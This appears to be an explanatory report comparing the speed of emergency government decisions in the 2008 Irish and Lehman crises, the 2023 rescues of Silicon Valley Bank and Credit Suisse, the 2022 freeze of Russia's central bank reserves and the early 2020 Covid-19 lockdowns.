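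Ireland's government moved much faster. Anglo Irish Bank was facing a run on 29 September, and ministers met through the night. At about 6.45 the next morning they published a 280-word statement guaranteeing €440 billion of the country's bank liabilities, according to The Irish Times. Parliament passed the law enacting the guarantee within three days. It covered deposits and much of what the banks had borrowed from professional investors. Shares in Irish banks rose sharply, and in October the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, called the guarantee "the cheapest bailout in the world so far", according to Slattery in *Banking crisis how the costs have evolved*.

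The banks' bad loans were far larger than the government had realised. Rescuing the banks cost the state about €64 billion, and in 2010 Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue programme from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Murphy, a journalist at the broadcaster RTÉ, put the likely net cost at about €40 billion after counting the state's remaining bank shares. The banks had made the bad loans before the guarantee, so it did not cause all of that loss, but it committed taxpayers to paying creditors who might otherwise have shared it.

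Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank in 2009, argued that the government should have kept the banks open with emergency loans while it consulted the European Central Bank and other governments. The emergency loans would have solved the immediate problem, a shortage of cash, and left the larger decision until officials knew more about the loans the banks had made. Honohan repeated the argument in a statement published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2015).

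Haste was only part of the mistake. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had formally noted a general guarantee as an option in January, February and June 2008, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report*. They had eight months to find out what such a promise might cost, but when the run came they still knew too little about the banks to judge it.

### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

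Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law". He and Geithner both said that Lehman did not have enough good collateral for the loan it needed. Paulson wrote that he and Geithner had repeatedly told Lehman's chief executive that the government could not put capital into an investment bank. They were right about capital, but that does not settle whether the Fed could have made a loan.

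The economist Laurence Ball thinks it could (Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*). Ball's simplest argument uses Lehman's balance sheet. On realistic valuations, the firm had assets and liabilities of about $570 billion each, and $115 billion of the liabilities was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded immediate payment, Lehman would have needed:

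$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

Lehman could have offered all $570 billion of its assets as collateral, about 25% more than the loan. Ball estimates that it would have needed much less than that loan, $88 billion, to survive for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing programme for investment banks accepted as collateral.

Ball also found no record that officials examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate before they let it fail, or that they discussed a legal barrier. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because markets had had time to prepare. On 7 October, he blamed a lack of collateral for the first time, and he later said he regretted not being more straightforward in the earlier testimony. When the Commission asked how large the shortfall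 had been, he did not give a figure.

Emails from the time support Ball's account. In July Hoyt wrote that the Fed had "plenty of legal authority" to lend. On 9 September Paulson's chief of staff, Jim Wilkinson, wrote that he could not stomach a bailout and that it would look terrible in the press. The Fed also refused to let Lehman's London business borrow from its programme for investment banks, but a week later it let the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so.

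The case against Ball depends mainly on what Lehman's assets were worth. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed had authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. Ball replies that the law in 2008 did not require a borrower to be solvent. But the margin in the balance-sheet calculation disappears if the assets lose about a fifth of their value. Bankers who examined Lehman's property holdings that weekend thought the holdings were badly overvalued. In July, a senior Fed economist, Patrick Parkinson, had warned that even $200 billion of loans might not save the firm without a buyer.

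Bernanke thought at the time that Lehman lacked capital. On the afternoon of 14 September he emailed a colleague that $12 billion from private firms plus Fed loans had apparently not been enough, and asked how much would have been needed. But officials had already told Lehman to file for bankruptcy. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, told colleagues soon afterwards that they had "no choice" because the Treasury would not put money in, but he also called the decision "a calculated bet", according to transcripts reported by Carrier Management (2014).

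Ball has the stronger case on why officials acted as they did. It is less certain that a loan to Lehman would have been lawful, because the legal test was whether the New York Fed was satisfied with the collateral. That test gave officials discretion to lend to AIG against hard-to-value shares in insurance companies and to refuse Lehman.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave officials a power they had lacked. The Treasury Secretary can now place a failing financial company in the hands of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that closes failed banks. For most companies, this first requires a two-thirds vote of both the Fed's Board and the FDIC's. The Secretary must also consult the President. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to rule. Bernanke said that regulators would probably have used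 this process to wind down Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG.

The Act also barred the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue a single company, as it had with AIG. Under that section, the Fed may now lend only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, may not lend to insolvent firms, and needs the Treasury Secretary's approval in advance. The FDIC guaranteed new bank debt in October 2008 without asking Congress, but it would now need Congress's approval for a similar programme. The TARP law had already barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again.

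These limits make it harder for a few officials to commit public money overnight, but they remove some of the powers that worked fastest in 2008. The new resolution process has more steps than the vote to rescue AIG, and regulators used other powers during the bank failures of March 2023.

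## The weekend bank rescues of March 2023

Over one weekend in March 2023, American officials closed two failing banks and promised to repay all their depositors. The next weekend, Swiss officials arranged the sale of Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks. The Americans used a 1991 law that covered both failures. The Swiss had a resolution law and a prepared plan, but they arranged the sale under emergency rules written that week. Swiss courts are still deciding whether part of the rescue was legal.

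### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in Santa Clara, California, held money for technology start-ups and their venture capital investors. Its deposits grew quickly during the pandemic, and it put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, the paper losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15.2 billion, nearly as much as its capital of $15.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank could wait for the bonds to recover as long as its depositors did not ask for their money. However, federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more than 94% of SVB's deposits were above that limit.

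On Wednesday 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise roughly $2 billion in capital. The same day, Silvergate, a smaller bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said it was shutting down. SVB's customers began to speculate on social media about whether their own bank was solvent.

On Thursday, depositors withdrew $42 billion from SVB, about a quarter of its deposits. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, tried to help it arrange collateral for a loan from the discount window, the Fed's regular facility for lending to banks. According to California's order closing the bank, SVB ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million.

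By Friday morning SVB expected withdrawal requests for another $100 billion, which together with Thursday's requests came to about 85% of its deposits. San Francisco Fed staff told the GAO that the bank did not have enough collateral to borrow what it needed. California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning, less than two days after the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023) contrasts this run, which took hours, with the runs of 2008, which took days.

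### How officials protected the depositors

California appointed the FDIC as SVB's receiver, which gave it control of the bank's assets and debts. The FDIC first moved the insured deposits to a new bank so that customers could access them on Monday. It told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest, which it would pay as it sold SVB's assets. Many of these depositors were companies that needed the money to pay wages.

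The FDIC could not simply decide to pay them in full. A 1991 law requires it to compare the ways of dealing with a failed bank and choose the one that costs its insurance fund least. It may not protect uninsured depositors if doing so would increase the fund's losses. The same law contains a *systemic risk exception*, which GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) sets out step by step:

1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board vote to recommend the exception in writing.
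2. At least two-thirds of the Fed's Board do the same.
3. The Treasury Secretary consults the President.
4. The Secretary determines that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that using the exception would avoid or reduce that harm.

Officials completed these steps in roughly two days. They gathered information on withdrawals from other banks and asked companies and investors what they would do on Monday. Signature Bank in New York had started losing deposits on Friday, and the state's regulator closed it on Sunday. At 6:15 that evening, Washington time, the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money. Their statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023), promised SVB's customers access to their money from Monday 13 March. The FDIC then moved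 all of SVB's deposits into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it ran until it could find a buyer.

The guarantee covered only two banks, but many others held bonds that had lost value, so the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program the same evening. It lent to banks for up to a year and valued their bonds at face value instead of market price. A bank with a $100 bond that would sell for $85 could borrow $100 against it to pay depositors, instead of selling the bond at a loss. The Fed used section 13(3), as it had for AIG in 2008. The programme met the limits that Congress added in 2010 because it was open to all eligible banks and the Treasury approved it that weekend. The Treasury also pledged $25 billion to cover possible losses.

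Withdrawals at banks outside the largest 25 slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the week after that. The GAO thinks the rescue probably helped, though it could not tell what would have happened otherwise. Despite the rescue, First Republic, in San Francisco, kept losing customers and failed on 1 May.

The FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost its fund $18.5 billion, including about $15.8 billion to cover uninsured deposits, according to Compliance Alliance. The law requires the FDIC to recover that cost through a special charge on banks. Large depositors also now have less reason to check whether a bank is safe, because they may expect another rescue.

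### What the supervisors already knew

The San Francisco Fed had noticed SVB's main weakness years earlier. In 2018 its examiners wrote that the bank's funding was concentrated and could leave at short notice, although its cash position looked strong. In 2020 they found that its stress tests did not show what would happen in a crisis lasting 30 days or less.

A more thorough review began in August 2021, after SVB had grown large enough to get a bigger supervisory team. On 2 November supervisors told the bank they had found basic flaws in how it prepared for withdrawals, and issued two "matters requiring immediate attention". In May 2022 they gave the bank seven more months to fix one of them. Until that June they still gave SVB the highest possible rating for liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when needed. In August they started drafting a memorandum of understanding, a non-public agreement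 that would have committed the bank to specific fixes. They were still working on it when SVB failed almost seven months later.

| Stretch | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning delay | 2 November 2021, liquidity findings | 9 March 2023, the run | 16 months |
| Decision time, closure | 9 March | 10 March | About a day |
| Decision time, full protection of deposits | 9 March | 12 March, evening | About 3 days |
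| Execution time, full protection of deposits | 12 March, evening | 13 March, morning | Overnight |

Counting the warning delay from the 2018 finding, which would make it more than four years, seems too harsh because SVB was then about a quarter of its later size and interest rates were low. The delay after the November 2021 findings is harder to excuse.

San Francisco Fed staff told the GAO that SVB was making changes and that problems of this scope took time to fix. But the Federal Reserve's own review, *Key Takeaways*, calls the supervision "too deliberative" and describes examiners who kept gathering evidence while they sought consensus. It also blames a policy change after 2018 that encouraged supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and take on more of the burden of proof themselves. SVB's good ratings as a smaller bank also made later downgrades harder.

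These explanations share a cause. Before the run, supervisors had to justify each step against a bank that was paying its customers and reporting profits. Once SVB could not pay, regulators had clear legal grounds to close it without another examination.

### The forced sale of Credit Suisse

The Swiss authorities had clearer warning of trouble at Credit Suisse. After years of scandals and large trading losses, rumours about the bank's health spread in October 2022, and customer deposits fell by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of the year. The financial regulator, FINMA, had been pressing the bank to change for much longer. By its own count, it inspected Credit Suisse 108 times between 2018 and 2022, listed 382 points that needed action, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. But FINMA had no power to fine the bank, and its repeated demands did not change how the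 bank was run.

The final run on Credit Suisse began on Wednesday 15 March 2023, when its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, ruled out investing more. Credit Suisse's shares fell by about a quarter that day. In the evening Switzerland's central bank, the Swiss National Bank, offered to lend to it. Credit Suisse soon said it would borrow up to 50 billion francs, but the loan did not stop the withdrawals.

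Credit Suisse was also running out of good collateral for further loans. Many countries have a public liquidity backstop, in which the state guarantees central bank loans to a failing bank beyond what its collateral can cover. The Swiss government had announced plans for one in March 2022, but a year later it had not sent parliament a bill. On 16 March 2023 the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss cabinet, created the backstop by emergency ordinance. The constitution lets the Council issue such temporary ordinances to counter serious threats to the country.

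On Sunday 19 March, the Council amended the ordinance and announced that the larger Swiss bank UBS would buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs. The package included:

- up to 200 billion francs in extra central bank loans, half of them guaranteed by the government;
- a government promise to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion;
- a rule that let the banks merge without a vote by either bank's shareholders, which would have taken weeks and might have failed;
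- a rule that let FINMA order Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds known as AT1s.

AT1 bonds pay high interest because a bank can cancel them in a crisis to increase its capital. Cancelling Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds angered investors because its shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lost anything, received one UBS share for about every 22 they held.

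Credit Suisse opened as usual on Monday. UBS completed the purchase 12 weeks later, on 12 June, but the announcement and the loans had already slowed the withdrawals. Officials made the main decisions within four days of the final run, but they had been preparing for the bank's failure since the autumn. Counted from then, the decision time is closer to five months.

### Why Switzerland did not use its resolution plan

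After 2008, Switzerland, like other countries with large banks, made Credit Suisse and its regulator, FINMA, prepare for the bank's failure. Under the resolution plan, FINMA would have cancelled the shares and the AT1 bonds and turned tens of billions of francs of other bonds into new shares. The holders of those other bonds would have become the owners, and the bank would have reopened on Monday with much more capital and no taxpayer money. FINMA kept the plan ready through the final weekend in case the sale fell through.

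The government preferred the sale partly because no country had used such a plan on a bank of that size, and markets were already nervous after the American failures. Imposing losses on many more bondholders could have frightened investors in other banks. The plan also dealt mainly with a lack of capital, but Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and had instead lost its customers' trust. A sale to UBS could restore that trust immediately because customers believed UBS was safe.

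The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, concluded in October 2023 that the plan could have worked. Nobody can test that judgement, but the case shows a problem with emergency plans that officials have never used. Officials had prepared this one for years and still thought it riskier than a deal they had negotiated in days. The plan was still useful because it gave them an alternative if UBS refused. The sale also left Switzerland with a bank whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual output, which would make the next rescue harder.

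In December 2024, a parliamentary commission of inquiry held Credit Suisse's managers and directors mainly responsible and found that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis. But it also found that the authorities had shared information poorly among themselves, and it criticised FINMA for loosening the bank's capital requirements in 2017 and the government for introducing the liquidity backstop too slowly. The government needed the emergency ordinance partly because it had not put the backstop into ordinary law in time.

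### What a weekend gives officials

Both rescues ended on a Sunday evening. From Friday night to Monday morning, stock exchanges are closed and the main systems for moving large sums between banks do not settle payments, so most of the money customers ask to transfer on Saturday stays in the bank until Monday. Officials therefore have about 48 hours to value the bank's assets, look for a buyer and hold votes while its position barely changes. The deadline is usually the opening of Asian markets, which is Sunday evening in Washington.

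The FDIC normally closes a failed bank after business hours on a Friday. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) could not last that long, so regulators closed it on Friday morning, which stopped withdrawals a few hours before the weekend would have. In Britain, the Bank of England used that weekend to sell SVB's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, under a permanent version of the law that Parliament had rushed through after the run on Northern Rock.

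A weekend is a useful pause because nobody has to order it. Depositors would take a closure announced on an ordinary Tuesday as a sign that something was badly wrong. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt had to close every bank in the United States to get a similar pause.

The weekend pause only applies to markets that close. Cryptocurrencies trade all weekend, and one of them, USDC, is supposed to be worth one dollar. Its issuer held $3.3 billion of the coin's reserves at SVB. The price fell below 90 cents on Saturday 11 March and recovered after Sunday's announcement. If ordinary bank payments also ran through the weekend, officials would have to decide while the run continued.

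A fixed deadline also weakens the government's position in negotiations. UBS knew that the Swiss authorities needed a deal before Monday, and it obtained a low price and a guarantee against losses. It also had only a few days to examine the bank it was buying.

### Challenges after the rescue

Parliament and the courts could examine the Swiss decisions only after they had taken effect. In April 2023 the lower house voted against the government's 109 billion francs of guarantees, but this changed nothing because a six-member parliamentary finance delegation had already committed the money on the weekend of the rescue.

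The most serious legal challenge came from the owners of the AT1 bonds. FINMA had based its write-off order on the new emergency rule and on the bonds' terms, which allowed a write-off if the bank needed extraordinary government support. The Federal Administrative Court revoked the order on 1 October 2025, two and a half years after the rescue. The court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) states that the write-off had no legal basis. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the judges found the emergency rule unconstitutional. They also held that the event that would have allowed a write-off under the bonds' terms had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements.

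The dispute over the bonds' terms concerns the difference between cash and capital. The government's support consisted largely of loans, which gave the bank cash but not capital. FINMA thought the bonds should absorb losses once a bank needs such loans to survive. The court disagreed, reasoning that a bank with enough capital has not reached the point at which the bonds should absorb losses.

FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court and noted that this was the first of about 360 cases. The lower court suspended the others and did not decide what should happen to the money. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

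The Supreme Court has supported the government in related cases. It rejected former shareholders' claims for compensation, and in written reasons published in September 2026 it accepted that the conditions for emergency law had existed, though according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) the judgment leaves some questions open. In October 2026 it ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top managers, as *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports. The Federal Administrative Court had ruled the opposite in 2025 because it read the law as allowing only a temporary suspension, an interpretation the Supreme Court found too narrow.

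These rulings improve FINMA's chances but do not settle the bond case. The Supreme Court could accept there was an emergency and still find that neither the emergency rule nor the bonds' terms allowed the write-off. UBS might then have to pay billions of francs, although Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, think it is unclear whether the bank would be liable. A ruling against FINMA would change who pays for the rescue but not restore Credit Suisse, which UBS absorbed in 2024.

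## Freezing Russia's central bank reserves in February 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. By the following Monday, the United States, the European Union (EU) and several allies had cut Russia's central bank off from about $300 billion of its reserves, without needing a vote in any legislature first. Governments had sanctioned central banks before, but never in such a large economy. The money is still frozen in late 2026, and EU governments disagree about what to do with it.

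### What the reserves were for

A central bank's reserves are its gold and its savings in foreign currency, mostly bonds and deposits. When people sell the country's currency and its value falls, the central bank can use reserves to buy that currency back. Reserves can also pay for essential imports. Both uses require money that foreigners will accept, so Russia could not keep its reserves in roubles.

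Countries usually keep dollar and euro reserves with American or European institutions. A euro bond, for example, exists as an entry in a depository's records, and its owner sells it by telling the depository to transfer it to the buyer. According to The Conversation, Russia kept much of its money in Western banks so that it could easily buy things in those markets. Gold is easier to keep at home. Exante Data's *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves* put Russia's total reserves at about $630 billion, including about $130 billion of gold inside the country.

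Russia had saved much of this money to protect itself against sanctions. Its reserves were $356 billion in 2014, according to Euromoney's *Russia’s economy*. *West to sanction Russia’s central bank* (Aris, 2022) reported that by 2022 they could pay for 17 months of imports, while economists consider three months the minimum. On the day of the invasion, the central bank spent some of the money to support the rouble after it fell to a record low, according to the BBC's *Why the world is waging economic war on Russia*.

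### From the invasion to the orders

The Financial Times' *The new era of financial warfare* (2022) gives the most detailed account of the decision. A few hours after Russian tanks entered Ukraine, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent the US government a written plan for sanctioning the central bank. Canada's prime minister raised the idea with G7 leaders that day. That night, the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued for it at an EU summit, reasoning that Russia would otherwise use its reserves to soften every other sanction.

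US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen feared that other countries would stop keeping their reserves in dollars if Washington could freeze them, according to CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025). On Saturday 26 February, she was still studying the details while European officials waited. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister, to speak to Yellen directly. Draghi and Yellen knew each other from when they led the European and American central banks, and by evening they had agreed on the freeze.

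The leaders then announced in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022) that they would act against the reserves "within the coming days". Announcing a freeze before imposing it would normally give the owner time to move the money. But it was Saturday night, and the closed markets gave officials a pause like the one bank regulators would use a year later. They still had to hurry, because Moscow had reportedly started placing orders to move funds, and banks needed a legal reason to refuse them by Monday morning. British Treasury officials worked through the weekend to be ready when the London markets opened at 7 a.m.

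The EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) banned transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets. The ban is one sentence long and took effect on 28 February, the day it was published. The United States issued its own order that day, described in the US Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). Canada's ban applied immediately, and Japan also joined. Britain announced that it intended to act, but this was not yet a binding order.

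Other American financial sanctions that week came with more notice. The restrictions on dealings with certain Russian banks and companies, issued on 24 February, took effect 30 days later (Federal Register, 2022). A notice period lets firms wind down their dealings, but notice of the reserve freeze would have let Russia empty its accounts.

| Stretch | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning delay | November 2021, intelligence on Russian troops | 24 February 2022, invasion | About 3 months |
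| Decision time, political agreement | 24 February | 26 February, evening | Under 3 days |
| Decision time, binding orders | 24 February | 28 February | About 4 days |
| Execution time | 28 February | 28 February | Hours |

During the three-month delay after the warning, Western governments held sanctions back as a threat, hoping to deter the invasion, and used the time to prepare.

### Why refusing transactions was enough

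The Government of Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022) explains that once banks are prohibited from dealing with Russia's central bank, it cannot convert its foreign assets into money it can use. Nobody had to seize or move the reserves, because the money stays where it is if a custodian does nothing. Officials therefore needed compliance from a small number of institutions that already had staff and systems for applying sanctions.

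The most important holder of the reserves was Euroclear, a depository in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. Euroclear could no longer pay Russia the interest on its bonds, or return the money when the bonds matured, so cash built up in its accounts. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion out of a balance sheet of €241 billion. Most of those assets belong to Russia's central bank. Other central banks also held Russian reserves. Quaglia and Verdun argue in *Weaponization of finance* that the freeze enlisted the euro area's central banks in financial warfare.

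The freeze's effect depended on the allies acting together. If the United States had acted alone, Russia could still have used its euros and pounds. With the main reserve currencies closed to them, the Russians "really couldn't find another convertible currency", said Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary.

Estimates of how much the freeze covered vary. Aris expected it to cover 40–60% of the reserves, while a research group cited by the Financial Times thought it had neutralised about two-thirds. Later reports put the frozen total at €260 billion (Meduza, 2026) and about €300 billion (The Brussels Times, *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year*, 2026). The lower figure is closer to $300 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

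### What officials had prepared

Sanctions planning began in November 2021, when Western intelligence found strong evidence of a Russian build-up near Ukraine. Senior American officials then averaged 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its members. The main contacts were Daleep Singh at the White House and Björn Seibert, chief of staff to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Her office ran the EU side itself because member states had weakened recent sanctions on Belarus by demanding exceptions for their own industries.

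The US and the EU also had legal instruments ready. The US order relied on an April 2021 executive order, which used a 1977 law giving the president emergency economic powers. The EU added its ban to a 2014 regulation. The US has similar standing powers over exports, and in 2026 it used export controls against an AI company.

Planners had done much less to prepare the freeze itself. They had concentrated on which Russian banks to remove from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. CNAS reports that neither side had thoroughly vetted a freeze, although Singh had long thought that President Joe Biden's threats of severe sanctions implied one. OMFIF's *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* (2022) argues that governments turned to this stronger measure because of European reluctance to cut Russia off completely from SWIFT.

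The months of calls still helped. American officials told ABC17 News that keeping the allies united had built enough trust for them to escalate quickly. The officials already knew whom to call and how to write the orders, so they could spend the three days deciding whether to act. The invasion also changed the politics. Hundreds of thousands of people protested in Europe, and on 24 February Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told EU leaders by video that they might not see him again.

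The leaders did not decide how the freeze would end. Six weeks later, Western governments had still not defined what Russia would have to do to get sanctions lifted.

### Whether Moscow expected it

An EU official told the Financial Times that "we took the Russians by surprise". Russia's decision to leave about half its reserves in dollars, euros and pounds while preparing an invasion that was certain to bring sanctions supports this, although officials who have just carried out a secret plan have an obvious reason to say it. The Irish Times reported that Elvira Nabiullina, the head of Russia's central bank, later called the freeze unprecedented and promised legal action.

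Russia had reduced its US holdings after 2014 as a precaution, and the reported orders before Monday suggest that someone saw the danger at the last moment. Moscow may have expected the United States to act against its reserves but doubted that Europe would join in. Washington had already sanctioned the central banks of Iran, Venezuela and North Korea.

Keeping the freeze a surprise had a drawback, because a threat works better if its target knows what it involves. Before the invasion, Biden threatened "the most severe sanctions that have ever been imposed" but did not mention the reserves. Explicitly threatening to freeze them might have deterred the invasion, or it might have prompted Russia to move them first.

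### The slower response of 2014

Western governments had responded more slowly and with weaker sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The EU adopted a law on 17 March to sanction those undermining Ukraine's territorial integrity, according to *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/336* (2022). It did not adopt broader economic sanctions until 31 July, four and a half months later. These restricted military goods, some oil technology and access to European capital markets, according to the Council of the EU (2022), but left Russia free to use its reserves.

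The rouble lost half its value against the dollar, and Russia's central bank spent $130 billion of its reserves to stabilise it, according to Fortune (2022). Oil prices also fell sharply that year, so sanctions did not cause all of the rouble's fall.

The EU could have adopted a freeze in 2014 by the same procedure it used in 2022, so a lack of legal power does not explain the delay. In 2014 the United States and Europe disagreed about how to respond, and the annexation of Crimea involved far less fighting than the attack on Kyiv. In 2022, planning had also started before the invasion. The regulation that the EU adopted in July 2014 was still useful, because the EU amended it eight years later.

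### What speed achieved

On Saturday night a senior American official predicted that the sanctions would push the rouble "into freefall". The rouble fell steeply on Monday, and Russia's central bank raised interest rates to 20%. The government then limited how much foreign cash people could take out of the country and imposed a 30% commission on individuals who bought foreign currency, according to Global Trade Alert's *Department of Treasury prohibits transactions with the Russian Central Bank* (2022). Within five weeks the rouble had recovered much of its loss.

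Energy sales helped Russia recover. The US Treasury exempted certain energy transactions on the day it imposed the freeze, and Europe kept buying Russian fuel, so Russia was still earning foreign currency even though it could not use its frozen reserves. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) acknowledges that military spending drove robust Russian growth from 2022, though the economy weakened markedly in 2025. The war is now in its fifth year.

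The quick decision kept Russia from moving the money. A week's delay would have given it several trading days to do so, and a later order could not easily have brought the money back. The frozen assets have since earned income for Ukraine's supporters, and by July 2026 Euroclear had paid the EU about €6.6 billion from the profits. But the freeze did not end the war, and there is no good way to measure how much harder it made the war for Russia.

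### Who controls the money now

Russia still owns the reserves. Until December 2025, the EU had to renew its freeze every six months by unanimous vote, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, so a single government could have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the EU banned transfers under a different treaty article, which allows emergency economic measures by majority vote. The new ban lasts until three conditions are met:

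- Russia stops the war.
- Russia pays Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy.

Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the EU regulation freezing the reserves is foreign policy presented as economics, and that the EU exceeded its powers by avoiding the unanimity rule. Russia's central bank has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

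The central bank has had more success in Russian courts. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay it about €200 billion in damages, and in July another court rejected Euroclear's appeal. EU law bars anyone from enforcing that judgment in the EU, but Russia could try to enforce it elsewhere. New EU rules of 23 July let European courts forbid such attempts. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) reports that the central bank suspects Euroclear of colluding with EU institutions over those rules and has asked a Brussels court to seize Euroclear's documents.

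Using the money has proved much harder than freezing it. In December 2025 EU leaders considered lending it to Ukraine, but Belgium, where most of it is held, objected strongly, and the leaders borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Four countries revived the idea in August 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*), and Belgium resisted again. In November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that including the assets in talks on the next EU budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). On 27 November EU leaders talked for 14 hours without agreeing on the budget or on a further loan to Ukraine of €45 billion (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*). They plan to return to the loan in mid-December, and the Commission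 must review the transfer ban by the end of the month.

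## The Covid-19 lockdowns of early 2020

Covid-19 is a respiratory disease that spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan to most of the world in early 2020. Vaccination did not begin until that December, so governments tried to slow the virus by keeping people apart. Their most drastic measure was a lockdown, an order for most people to stay home except for essentials. A lockdown works only if millions of people change how they live, whereas freezing Russia's reserves two years later required a few custodians to cooperate. Several governments took weeks to accept that they had an emergency, then ordered a lockdown within days.

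### From the first reports to the orders

On 27 December 2019 a hospital in Wuhan reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to the local disease control centre. Four days later China notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of 27 cases. City officials said they had found no clear evidence that the disease spread from person to person, and in early January police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the outbreak. The Chinese government did not publicly confirm person-to-person spread until 20 January. Three days later, at about 2 a.m. on 23 January, Wuhan's authorities announced that public transport and departing trains and flights would stop at 10 a.m. By then, according to the mayor, about five million people had left the city, many of them for the Lunar New Year holiday.

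Taiwan acted on China's report the day it came out. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* reports that officials set up a task force on 31 December and began health checks on board flights from Wuhan. From 5 January they tested recent travellers from Wuhan for 26 viruses if they had a fever or respiratory symptoms, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. They also sent two experts to Wuhan to investigate. By the time Taiwan found its first case, around 20 January, it had opened a central command centre for the epidemic. Without a national lockdown, it had recorded only 679 cases and seven deaths by 30 November 2020, as *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports.

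For countries further away, 30 January is a fairer starting point, because the WHO declared an international emergency that day and the virus had by then reached several countries outside China. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* begins its British timeline earlier, with a 2 January notice on ProMed, a service that alerts health workers to new diseases, but that notice concerned a mystery illness in one Chinese city.

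Italy declared a state of emergency on 31 January and stopped flights from China, but did not restrict daily life. Around 21 February, a hospital in Lombardy diagnosed Covid-19 in a patient who had not been to China. The government locked down the affected towns within two days and closed schools nationwide on 5 March. It locked down the whole country on 9 March, when Italy had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, 2021).

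Britain at first tried only to slow the spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that by 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that the existing approach could overwhelm hospitals. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and closed schools, pubs and restaurants on 20 March. On 23 March the Prime Minister told people to stay at home. Most did so immediately, although police could not enforce the rule until regulations came into force on 26 March.

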